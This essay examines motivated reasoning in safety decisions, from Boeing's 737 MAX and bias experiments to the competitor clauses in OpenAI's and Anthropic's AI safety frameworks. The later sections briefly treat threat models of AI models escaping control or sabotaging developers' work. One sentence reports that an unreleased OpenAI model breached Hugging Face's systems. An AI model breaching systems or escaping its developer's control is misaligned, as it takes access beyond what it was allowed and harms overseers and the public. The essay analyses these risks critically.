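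In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, unless Boeing fixed MCAS, the MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came three months later.

The estimated total of 15 crashes makes the decision look indefensible, but the same estimate implied a much smaller risk in the short term. If we assume a fleet lifetime of 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one every two years, and about a 12% chance of a crash in the next three months. The chance would have been even lower at the time, because Boeing had delivered only a few hundred of the more than 3,600 aircraft that airlines had ordered. Someone who expected a fix soon could have found that risk tolerable. However, the calculation is only as reliable as the estimate, and the FAA had just learned that Boeing had not repeated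 its failure analysis after enlarging MCAS.

The FAA defended its decision by saying it lacked the data to justify grounding the aircraft. As on the night before Challenger's launch, the burden of proof fell on the case against flying, so doubt counted in favour of flying. China, the European Union and Canada all grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March 2019. They are unlikely to have had better data than the FAA, so they probably required less proof. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff that December that he was not familiar with the details of the estimate.

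### The dispute over pilots and airlines

The strongest evidence for blaming the crews comes from the day before the Lion Air crash, when the same aircraft developed the same fault on another flight. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to switch off power to the stabilizer. They landed safely. The captain then left this out of the maintenance log, so the next crew had no warning.

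Lion Air had other failings. The faulty sensor was a refurbished part that a mechanic had just fitted, and the photographs he offered as proof of the repair showed a different aircraft. The European Union had banned the airline from 2007 to 2016. At Ethiopian Airlines, the first officer had only 207 hours on the 737, and the captain had reportedly not trained on the airline's MAX simulator. The FAA had published the runaway stabilizer instructions four months before the Ethiopian crash.

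Both captains had more than 5,000 hours on 737s. The safety board's investigators compared the two fatal flights with the one that landed and found that none of the three crews had responded as Boeing assumed. A broken sensor set off several alarms at once, which made the fault look unlike an ordinary runaway stabilizer. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that designers remove hazards where they can and rely on pilots as little as possible.

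The airlines' failings help explain why the Lion Air sensor was faulty and why its last crew was unprepared, but they do much less to excuse the four-second assumption, because Boeing knew who its customers were. Lion Air's 2011 order for 230 aircraft, 201 of them MAXs, was the largest single order in Boeing's history.

When the FAA (2021) reviewed the redesigned aircraft, the first two safety issues it listed were MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands. Boeing engineers had raised both before the original aircraft was certified.

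### Motivated reading, concealment and error

Some of what Boeing did was concealment, which can be explained without a theory about how companies read ambiguous evidence. In 2013 its staff agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim, an older system. They warned in their minutes that presenting it as a new function could bring "greater certification and training impact". Boeing replies that the team decided to keep the name MCAS. The House committee accepts that the description was technically accurate and that Boeing gave the FAA information about MCAS.

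On the morning that managers approved the enlarged MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to leave the system out of the flight manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know that MCAS had been enlarged, and the committee could not establish whether the pilot knew.

The clearest case is a cockpit alert meant to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing discovered that the alert did not work on most MAX aircraft. The company put off the repair until 2020 and drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. The FAA learned of the fault only after the Lion Air crash. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reported that an international panel found Boeing had withheld key information from pilots and regulators. In a milder covering letter, the panel's chair asked whether "inadequate communications"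 were partly responsible.

Other failures look like ordinary mistakes, which also happen in companies without a rival. The alert didn't work because the software tied it to an optional display, an error Boeing had missed in its own test in 2015. When an engineer asked in June 2016 what MCAS would do with a faulty sensor reading, a colleague wrongly replied that it would shut down immediately. There is no sign that the answer was dishonest.

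The best candidates for motivated reasoning are Boeing's treatment of the ten-second result, the June 2016 review and the decision not to repeat the failure analysis. Each time, the people involved settled on the view that protected the schedule and the promise to airlines. Boeing had earlier built a more cautious MCAS for an air force tanker. It used two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation and switched off when the pilot pulled back on the stick. The comparison is imperfect because the tanker was a different aircraft for a military customer, but Boeing did know how to build the safer system.

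Boeing's choices were also bad for Boeing. By January 2020 the crashes had cost it nearly $19 billion. Avoiding simulator training spared Boeing a rebate to Southwest of at most $400 million, so it was worth the risk only if the chance of such a loss was below about 2%. Other airlines also valued the promise of no simulator training, which would raise that threshold somewhat. A company rationally pursuing its own interests would at least have repeated the failure analysis, so self-deception seems more likely than a deliberate gamble.

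However, the error may have a more innocent explanation. Boeing's test pilots were prominent among those who dismissed the engineer's concerns in 2016. They were highly skilled and knew MCAS existed, so they may have overestimated how quickly an ordinary crew would recognise the fault. Nobody can tell from the records how much of the error came from that and how much from commercial pressure, because the MAX programme can't be rerun without competition from Airbus. Experimenters can make a similar comparison on a small scale by giving people the same evidence and changing only which answer is rewarded.

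## Experiments on judgement when one answer pays

Experimenters can give people the same evidence, choose who gains from which conclusion, and see whether the conclusions differ. In most of the best-known experiments they do, even when people have a reason to be accurate. Psychologists disagree more about why this happens than about whether it does. The participants were mostly students and members of the public with a few dollars at stake.

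### Why ambiguity matters

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) gives the standard account of motivated reasoning. Kunda argues that people who want to reach a particular conclusion look for a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion only if they find one. The bias enters during the search. Someone who wants to believe she will do well at university, for example, may recall her past successes more readily than her failures and still feel objective, without noticing that she also knows enough to argue the opposite. But people still need a justification, so they come to believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits".

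If Kunda is right, the effect of a motive depends on how ambiguous the evidence is. Suppose an evaluator who wants a release can always find respectable reasons to halve the weight of a worrying result. In the earlier example, where the chance of danger started at 5% and the company would stop at 10%, this was enough to let the release go ahead. But if the result had been twenty times as likely to come from a dangerous model as from a safe one, halving its weight would still have left a 34% chance of danger, and the company would have stopped. The same bias changes the decision only in the ambiguous case. A developer's good record in clear cases is therefore weak evidence about how it handles ambiguous ones.

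Critics in the 1970s argued that psychologists could explain all the evidence for motivated reasoning without referring to motives. People might draw flattering conclusions because those conclusions seemed more plausible, given what they already believed. Kunda regarded this as the most damaging criticism of the early research, and it is fair to ask whether it applies to each experiment.

### Second looks at bad news

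Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) told participants they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes how each participant put a drop of saliva on a strip and waited to see whether it turned green. Some believed green meant they had the deficiency, and others believed it meant they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, so the result was good news for the first group and bad news for the second. Those who got bad news waited roughly half a minute longer before accepting it, and about half of them tested themselves again, compared with fewer than one in five of those who got good news.

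The critics' explanation is quite plausible here. Most people have good reason to think they are healthy, so it makes sense for them to check a result that suggests otherwise. A developer whose earlier models caused no serious harm could give the same reason for checking an alarming test result.

Even sensible checks do damage if people apply them only to bad news. Suppose a test catches 70% of dangerous models, and the company reruns it once after any alarming result and clears the model if it passes the second time. The test now has to catch a dangerous model twice, which happens 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time if the two runs are independent. This can happen without anyone lying, and every rerun may have had a good reason, such as a suspected fault in the test.

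The policy would also look good to the people running it. Suppose the test wrongly flags 20% of safe models. The rerun cuts this to 4%. If 5% of models are dangerous, the rerun rightly clears about 14 safe models for every dangerous one it lets through. The staff would therefore learn from experience that alarming results usually go away.

| Rule | Dangerous models caught | Safe models wrongly stopped |
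|---|---|---|
| One run | 70% | 20% |
| Rerun alarming results, and one pass clears the model | 49% | 4% |
| Rerun reassuring results, and one alarm stops the model | 91% | 36% |
| Run the test three times on every model and go with the majority | 78% | 10% |

Running the test three times on every model does better on both measures than running it once, but takes longer. The 49% catch rate applies only if the runs are independent. A rerun that uses the same questions will tend to repeat the first result, and the catch rate would then be somewhere between 49% and 70%.

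### Two sides reading one file

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews lawsuit experiments that are less open to the objection about prior beliefs, because the researchers assigned the motive at random. They gave pairs of students the same file on a road accident and made one student the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Each student predicted what a judge had awarded, with a small bonus for accuracy, and then the pair tried to agree on a settlement. Plaintiffs predicted about $18,500 more than defendants on average, and 28% of pairs failed to settle.

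In another version, the students read the file before they learned which side they were on. The gap in predictions fell to about $7,000, and only 6% of pairs failed to settle. So most of the bias arose while the students were reading. Babcock and Loewenstein attribute it to students evaluating the information in the file selectively. Warning students about the bias helped little, but asking them to list the weaknesses in their own case helped a great deal.

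Kunda reports a similar pattern in research on accuracy. People who expect to justify their judgements to others often reason more carefully, but only if they learn this before they see the evidence. This suggests that an AI developer who resolves to be objective after seeing the results has done so too late. Developers would do better to write down beforehand what each result will mean, as OpenAI partly does with its warning scores. A developer's own staff can't use the students' best protection, because they know which side they are on before they read anything.

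Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the lawsuit experiment in a computer laboratory and got results "largely in line" with the original. Legal training doesn't seem to remove the bias. Stark and Milyavsky, in a study of 468 students at twelve American law schools, summarise earlier research as showing that lawyers and law students are on average overconfident about their cases and judge fairness in their own side's favour.

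Other experiments on self-serving beliefs have replicated less well. In 2015, Di Tella and colleagues reported that people who had more opportunity to take money from a partner persuaded themselves that the partner was corrupt. Verrina (2025), in *Upset but (almost) correct*, ran a similar experiment with more participants and did not find the main effects; if anything, participants' beliefs tended in the opposite direction.

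### Auditors who work for the client

Auditors are a closer match for AI evaluators, because they have a professional duty to be accurate and a client who wants a particular answer. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them, a theory they call "moral seduction".

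Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms five invented cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

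This evidence is modest, since chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in 27. But the setting probably weakened the effect. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and all the auditors had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. Auditors who worked out their own answer before judging the company's were not significantly less biased, which counts a little against having reviewers form their own view first as a remedy.

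The second experiment tested whether people believed their biased answers. Its 112 participants worked in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, and everyone read the same file about a company for sale. The agents advised their clients and then wrote a private valuation that only the experimenters would see. They earned a $3 bonus if their valuation was within $3 million of a panel of professors' estimate, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents had no reason to flatter their clients in private, so they apparently believed their biased valuations.

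Participants also underestimated how much their role had shifted their valuations. When asked, the two groups reported shifts that accounted for only about $1 million of the $7.8 million gap between them. In a third experiment, 57% of agents bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25% were. An investigator would therefore learn rather little by asking AI evaluators whether commercial pressure affects their judgement, even if the evaluators answered honestly.

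The form of pay made no significant difference to the private valuations. Agents on a flat fee took their client's side, as did agents who earned more when the client got a better price. Money may still matter, because the second experiment had only 56 agents, about nine for each combination of side and pay, and could have detected only a large effect. The sums were also a few dollars rather than shares in a company worth $2 trillion. But the flat-fee agents show that people can take their client's side without a financial stake in the outcome. If the same is true of AI evaluators, a developer that stopped paying its safety staff in shares would remove only part of the problem.

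Moore and colleagues can't be certain that a motive caused the bias. An agent who has spent half an hour thinking of reasons why a company is valuable will remember those reasons more easily, whatever she wants to be true. The cause hardly matters to someone relying on her valuation, but it does affect the remedy. Moore and colleagues doubt that harsher penalties would work, because people can't correct a bias they don't know they have. Punishment is also unlikely, and would come long after a client's displeasure.

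### Drug trials

In drug research, where the stakes are large and trained scientists do the work, company-sponsored studies tend to favour the product. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, pooled 75 papers that compared company-sponsored drug and device studies with others. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The reviewers rated the quality of evidence as moderate for the first figure and low for the second.

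Standard checks for bias in a study's methods did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most of these checks and better on blinding (keeping patients and researchers from knowing who received which treatment). Across six papers, the reviewers found that sponsored studies' conclusions agreed with their results less often than those of other studies. This is the review's most direct sign of scientists interpreting evidence in the sponsor's favour. The reviewers found no clear difference in how studies reported harms, but this finding rested on four papers and very weak evidence. AI safety tests are mostly about harm, so the review is least informative on the question most relevant to them.

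Sponsored trials might also produce better results because companies sponsor trials of better drugs or test them against weaker alternatives. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, addressed this by comparing trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other but had different sponsors. For example, the antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in twelve of the fourteen trials funded by its maker, Wyeth, but in only one of the three with other funding. Across all the trials, a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker was involved.

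Most of that effect came from publication bias. Trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were more likely to be published, and the effect shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. It was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance, although other rules and habits changed at the same time. The drug evidence is therefore mainly about which results outsiders see. An AI developer could produce the same distortion by running ten tests and describing only the six most reassuring in its system card, even if its staff interpreted all ten correctly.

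### How denial could spread

Most of these experiments concern individuals or pairs. Colleagues might correct one another's judgement or make it worse. *Groupthink*, a 2013 paper by the economist Roland Bénabou, gives a mathematical model of when they would make it worse.

People in the model work on a joint project and receive bad news about it. Each can accept the news and stop, or ignore it and carry on. Ignoring it wastes effort on a bad project but spares them from dreading what is coming. Each person's choice depends on what their colleagues do.

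A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Ten people work on a project that has gone bad. Anyone who ignores the bad news carries on, losing 20 and making each colleague lose 10. Anyone who accepts it stops, but suffers dread now equal to half the losses they expect their colleagues to cause them. If the other nine have stopped, the tenth has nothing to dread, and ignoring the news would lose her 20 for no benefit. If the other nine carry on, she will lose 90 whatever she does, and accepting the news adds 45 in dread. Ignoring it spares her that 45 and loses her only 20. Ignoring the news becomes the better choice once more than four colleagues do the same, so the same ten people could end up either all accepting it or all ignoring it.

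Denial spreads this way only when one person's denial makes the others' prospects worse. If a colleague's overconfidence helps everyone, for instance by making him work harder on a project that is still worthwhile, the truth becomes easier to face, which limits denial. Denial also tends to spread down a hierarchy, because senior people's mistakes do the most damage to everyone else.

The model assumes that people are distressed by losses they expect, that they can put bad news out of their minds with some effort, and that their fortunes depend on what their colleagues do. It shows that denial could spread among otherwise rational people, but it can't show that this has happened in any particular company.

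An AI developer meets the condition about colleagues if its models are dangerous, since a reckless release would harm its staff along with everyone else. An employee who resigns no longer has to work on the project but is still exposed to any danger it poses to the public. The same reasoning could apply between companies, because a developer that expects its rivals to continue regardless has less to gain from facing bad news about the technology.

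### Fear as a motive

None of the experiments above used people who evaluate AI models, but a direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could give evaluators the same ambiguous results, tell half that the model was their employer's and half that it came from a company they had no connection with, and compare the verdicts.

It isn't clear whether these results apply to AI developers, because their staff have motives that the experiments' participants lacked. Many hold shares in their employer, but many also joined because they think advanced AI could be catastrophic, a fear that people who join drug companies don't usually have about the companies' products.

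That fear may make evaluators more careful, since they have a strong reason not to miss a real danger. Kunda's review suggests that care helps only when people have a better method to turn to. Without one, trying harder can leave the bias in place or make judgement worse. Evaluators of AI models often lack such a method, because there is no agreed way to estimate the chance of a catastrophe from a test score.

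Fear can also bias people towards alarm. Someone who has spent years warning about AI has a reason to want to be right, and may accept an alarming result quickly but rerun a reassuring one. In a company with both kinds of employee, the two biases would cancel out only if they were about equally strong and both groups had a similar say in the decision, but at OpenAI the chief executive has the final say.

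Fear of AI does not always count against a release either. Employees who believe that AI is dangerous, and that their own company is more careful than its rivals, can conclude that the world is safer if their company stays ahead, which requires it to keep releasing models. This argument may be correct, but it is also the kind of justification Kunda describes, one that could persuade a neutral observer, and it allows employees who own shares to favour a release both because they fear AI and because they would gain financially.

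## The case for adjusting safeguards to what competitors do

Employees who believe the world is safer with their own company in front are using an argument that also underlies the competitor clauses in two leading developers' safety frameworks. Defenders of these clauses think a company that stops alone may even do harm if less careful companies carry on. Under this marginal risk argument, a release should be judged by how much danger it adds to the danger other developers' systems already pose. If this argument is right, a company that relaxes a safeguard because of a rival may be judging the evidence correctly.

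### Why a careful developer might not stop

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes the argument most fully. Before February 2026, Anthropic had committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now thinks this was the wrong target, because society faces the combined risk from all developers' models. If one developer stopped to build safeguards and the others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that stopped would also lose its ability to do safety research.

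The case for adjusting safeguards to what competitors do combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that Claude's refusal to help a terrorist prevents nothing if the terrorist can get the same help from another company's model. The second is that a company with the most capable models can study them, show rivals that safeguards are affordable and get governments to listen, and that it may lose all of these advantages if it falls behind.

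In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) relies on something like the second claim. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it, so it would matter who they are. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

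Anthropic accepts that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", but changed its policy because it thought the situation likely enough to prepare for.

### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI's clause, in the April 2025 version of its framework, applies if another frontier developer releases a system above one of OpenAI's capability thresholds without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires of its own models in that area, but it must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim.

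These conditions are demanding, but OpenAI also takes rivals into account at a less visible point. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, one of the four factors it considers is the "baseline risk from other deployments". It estimates this from other companies' models and what is publicly known about their safeguards. OpenAI doesn't have to confirm anything rigorously or announce anything at this stage. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore help OpenAI's own be judged sufficient without OpenAI invoking the clause, and a reader of the system card might not be able to tell.

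OpenAI does not appear to have published the acknowledgement that using the clause would require. The clause may not last. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it had first outlined years earlier. No rewritten version seems to be public yet. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 framework when it announced that the company's Astra model had reached the highest cybersecurity threshold.

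### Anthropic's three promises

Anthropic's policy has one column for what the company plans to do regardless of other companies and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two columns nearly match for models that could help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its current protections for these models, and the policy has no clause releasing it from that promise because of what competitors do.

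The columns differ most for models that could automate AI research itself. Anthropic recommends that a developer of such models make a strong argument that not even a team backed by a leading state could use or steal them to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to work towards this standard, for example by doing ambitious security research and by logging and analysing all critical development activity. It says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about the safety of AI this advanced.

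The promises to delay also apply only to these models, which Anthropic calls "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if it sees or expects AI capabilities improving at double their earlier rate, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. Doubling the rate would fit two years of normal progress into one. If the effective scale of models normally grew 9-fold in a year, it would instead grow 81-fold.

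An appendix to the policy sets out what Anthropic promises in three situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic needs to have | What it promises | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | A highly capable model, now or imminently, and "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
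| Competitors have strong safety measures | "Strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed these competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, as needed, until it does |
| One competitor has a better safeguard | "Strong evidence" that the safeguard is significantly better and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor | A significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

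The table has no row for a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. This situation worries Anthropic most, and Anthropic has not promised to delay in it. The omission is consistent with the argument, because stopping alone would do the least good here, but it means the promises cover the easier cases. The second row's condition also becomes harder to meet as the industry grows. If Anthropic had an 80% chance of finding strong evidence about each of four competitors, and these chances were independent, it would have strong evidence about all four only 41% of the time (0.8^4).

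Uncertainty about rivals has opposite effects under OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival has been careless before it lowers its own requirements, so if it can't tell, the requirements stay the same. Anthropic has promised to delay only if it has clear evidence that it is ahead or strong evidence that its competitors are careful, so if it can't tell, it doesn't have to delay. A similar burden of proof at NASA and the FAA meant that doubt counted in favour of flying.

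Anthropic adds that it will often not know which situation it is in and will have to use its best judgement. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the table doesn't cover. These are statements of intent, and an outsider could not easily show that the company had failed to act on them.

Anthropic has separate rules for a decision to proceed that rests partly on marginal risk. If it has determined that the industry's systems together pose a high absolute risk, it must publish a comparison of its capabilities and safeguards with competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal risk argument plays "a major role", the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, can no longer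 approve the report without explicit approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to choose some of its directors independently of shareholders.

This is a real check, because it forces a company to say publicly that it considers the overall danger high, but it applies only after Anthropic has reached that conclusion. As long as its staff find the risk low in absolute terms, they do not need the marginal argument, and they avoid the disclosures and the extra votes. The rules therefore give executives a small additional reason to prefer the reassuring reading of ambiguous evidence. The same Responsible Scaling Officer also makes the judgement calls about what the policy means, presumably including whether a role was "major". Nothing suggests that Anthropic has abused this. METR agreed with the company in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"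 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, although it thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

Other developers have used similar reasoning. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and the company's own adoption of them could depend on whether other companies adopted them too. Meta's framework of the same month based its threshold on whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, which requires comparing the model with existing tools.

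That last choice matters because the baseline moves when developers compare their models with existing tools. Suppose ten developers release models one after another, and each adds no more than 5% to the risk already present. Each can call its contribution small, but together they could raise the risk by up to 63% (1.05^10). The baseline for O-ring damage moved in much the same way. OpenAI avoids the problem in its biology threshold by comparing its models with the tools of 2021. Anthropic does much the same for novel weapons, where its example of a baseline is a world with only the best models of 2023. But neither company has fixed the baseline in its competitor clauses, which use whatever rivals are doing at the time.

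### How the promise to pause changed

Anthropic's commitment always had an exception. Its first policy, in September 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments and in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second policy, in October 2024, kept the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but a footnote extended the exception to ordinary competitors. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and created a serious risk for the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, reasoning that it would add little to the risk.

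Two smaller changes followed in 2025, both recorded in the policy's changelog. In March, Anthropic withdrew its promise to define each level of its framework before building models at the level below, saying the promise added unnecessary complexity. This weakens the charge, in the post about the Apollo programme, that Anthropic still hadn't kept the promise by April 2026, since the company had publicly dropped it a year earlier. In May, the month it switched on its third-level safeguards, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves those safeguards had to stop. It argued that the main danger at that level was large numbers of users getting round a model's filters, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model made little difference. That may well be right, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just as the company needed to meet it.

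The third policy, of February 2026, reversed the default. The second required Anthropic to stop if a dangerous model lacked adequate safeguards, unless it invoked an exception. Under the third, Anthropic may continue unless one of the situations in its table applies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that the company would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. This is too strong, because Anthropic no longer promises to stop in that case but hasn't said it will continue. In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. Any company has that freedom, though, and people valued the earlier promise because it seemed to limit Anthropic's freedom to continue.

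This is the main complaint of Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argues that Anthropic broke promises on which people had relied, and that this makes future agreements harder to reach, both between developers and between developers and governments. He gives the company credit for announcing the change in advance rather than quietly ignoring its policy when the time came. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change within Anthropic, takes the view that the specific commitments were a mistake in the first place and that ambitious public goals work better. (Mowshowitz notes that Karnofsky wasn't at the company when it made them.)

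The old footnote is a partial defence for Anthropic, since a careful reader in 2024 could have seen that the promise had an exception. But few people plan around footnotes, and the exception applied only if a rival had already created a serious risk, which had not happened when Anthropic rewrote the policy.

Mowshowitz also objects that the new policy depends on trust, because Anthropic can change it at any time. The record supports the second point, since the company issued five versions between February and July 2026 and revised the automated-research threshold in two of them. Under the July revision, AI that greatly speeds up research doesn't meet the threshold if the overall pace of progress stays level, for example because other sources of progress are declining. A suspicious reader could see this as moving the threshold out of reach.

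If that was the aim, it didn't work for long. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, and did not claim that any existing model had met it. The day before, it had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

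The determination makes the appendix matter in practice, since two of its three rows apply when Anthropic is about to develop a highly capable model. On a plain reading, though, Anthropic would have trouble establishing the facts for either row. OpenAI is too close for Anthropic to have clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Strong evidence that every competitor has contained the risk is also unlikely, given that an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, earlier in the year. Anthropic could therefore have concluded that the appendix did not require it to delay. But it paused the general release of new frontier models at the end of November, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The appendix is therefore a poor guide to how cautious the company will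 be, in this case because Anthropic did more than the text required.

### When attackers can go elsewhere

Whether relaxing safeguards does any harm depends largely on how easily attackers can move between systems. Suppose five developers' models each face the same number of misuse attempts. If one careless developer lets through 50% of them and the other four each let through 1%, then 10.8% of all attempts succeed.

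The four careful developers now cite the careless one and relax their safeguards until they let through 40% of attempts. Each can still truthfully claim to be more protective than that developer, but 42% of all attempts now succeed, nearly four times as many as before. If they relax one at a time, each raises the overall success rate by 7.8 percentage points.

So far the example assumes that attackers stay with whichever system they happen to use. If every attacker finds and uses the weakest system, 50% succeed whether the other four are strict or lax, and the strict safeguards were achieving nothing. Real attackers probably fall somewhere in between:

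| Attackers who go straight to the weakest system | Success rate if the other four let through 1% | Success rate if the other four let through 40% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 42.0% |
| Half | 30.4% | 46.0% |
| Nine in ten | 46.1% | 49.2% |
| All | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Even when half the attackers switch, relaxing the safeguards raises the success rate by about half. The marginal risk argument holds only if nearly all of them switch, and to do that they must know which system is weakest, be able to get access to it and find it capable enough for their purpose. The last condition is the most doubtful for the companies that use the argument, because a developer with an unusually capable model can't easily claim that attackers would do as well elsewhere. Anthropic's table is consistent with this, since the company promises most when it has a clear lead.

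In the example, OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay "more protective" than a rival's restricts it very little, since a developer that lets through 40% satisfies it. Nearly all the restriction comes from the requirement not to increase the overall risk meaningfully. If OpenAI applied that requirement honestly, it would have to refuse to relax its safeguards in every row of the table except the last and perhaps the third. But it would need to know how many attackers switch, and no standard test measures that.

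Strict safeguards also have a value that the table leaves out, because careless developers sometimes improve, perhaps when a government makes them. If the worst of the five tightened its safeguards to let through only 1% of attempts, and the others had stayed strict, no more than 1% would succeed anywhere. If the others had relaxed, attackers who switch would move to them and succeed 40% of the time, and a government would have to correct all five developers instead of one.

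### Accidents don't move to a competitor

Substitution applies only to misuse, because it depends on an attacker choosing between developers' models. If a model escapes its developer's control or sabotages the developer's work, that danger adds to whatever danger rivals create. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one developer has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in this way and four others have a 1% chance each. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is 13.5%. If the four relax their safeguards until each has a 5% chance, the total rises to 26.7%, even though each is still half as likely as the first developer to cause a catastrophe.

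For accidents, then, the case for continuing has to depend on a developer's influence over its competitors. Using the same numbers, if a careful developer with a 1% risk stopped altogether, the other four would have a combined risk of 12.7%. To justify continuing, its research, example and lobbying would have to cut their combined risk by roughly a fourteenth, to about 11.8%. A company at the frontier could plausibly manage this, although nobody has measured such an effect.

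If the same developer relaxed its safeguards until its own risk was 5%, it would have to reduce the others' combined risk to about 8.1%, a cut of more than a third. The argument from influence is therefore a reasonable defence of a developer that stays in the race with strong safeguards. It is a much weaker defence of lowering them, and competitor clauses can permit both. (The developer might need to lower some of them to keep up, in which case the two can't be separated. But it would then have to show that it was buying a lot of influence.)

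### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models how far competition alone could reduce safety. In the two-team version, both teams race to build a powerful AI first, and one is more skilled. Each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and more safety slows it down. The winner causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus its safety level, so a winner with a safety level of 0.4 has a 60% chance of causing one.

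A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a safe victory by the other team at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 1 regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster, while a team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins as long as the victory is safe.

The lead, *d*, is measured so that a leader with *d* = 0.2 can choose 0.2 more safety than its rival and still draw level. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the team behind can win by choosing very slightly less than *s* − *d*. Its expected payoff from doing so is about *s* − *d*, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it lets the leader win. It will therefore undercut the leader whenever *s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. The leader knows this, so the most safety it can choose without being undercut is *d*/*e*, or complete safety if its lead is at least *e*.

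With a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80% if *e* is 1, 60% if *e* is 0.5, and zero if *e* is 0.2. The dangerous case is therefore a close race between teams that fear each other's victory, in which neither team gains by being more careful alone. This is the formal counterpart of Anthropic's argument. The formula also supports the first row of Anthropic's table, because a lead gives a team room to be careful. But it also shows that fear of the other side winning is part of the danger, so developers who tell their staff that a rival's victory would be a disaster are raising *e*.

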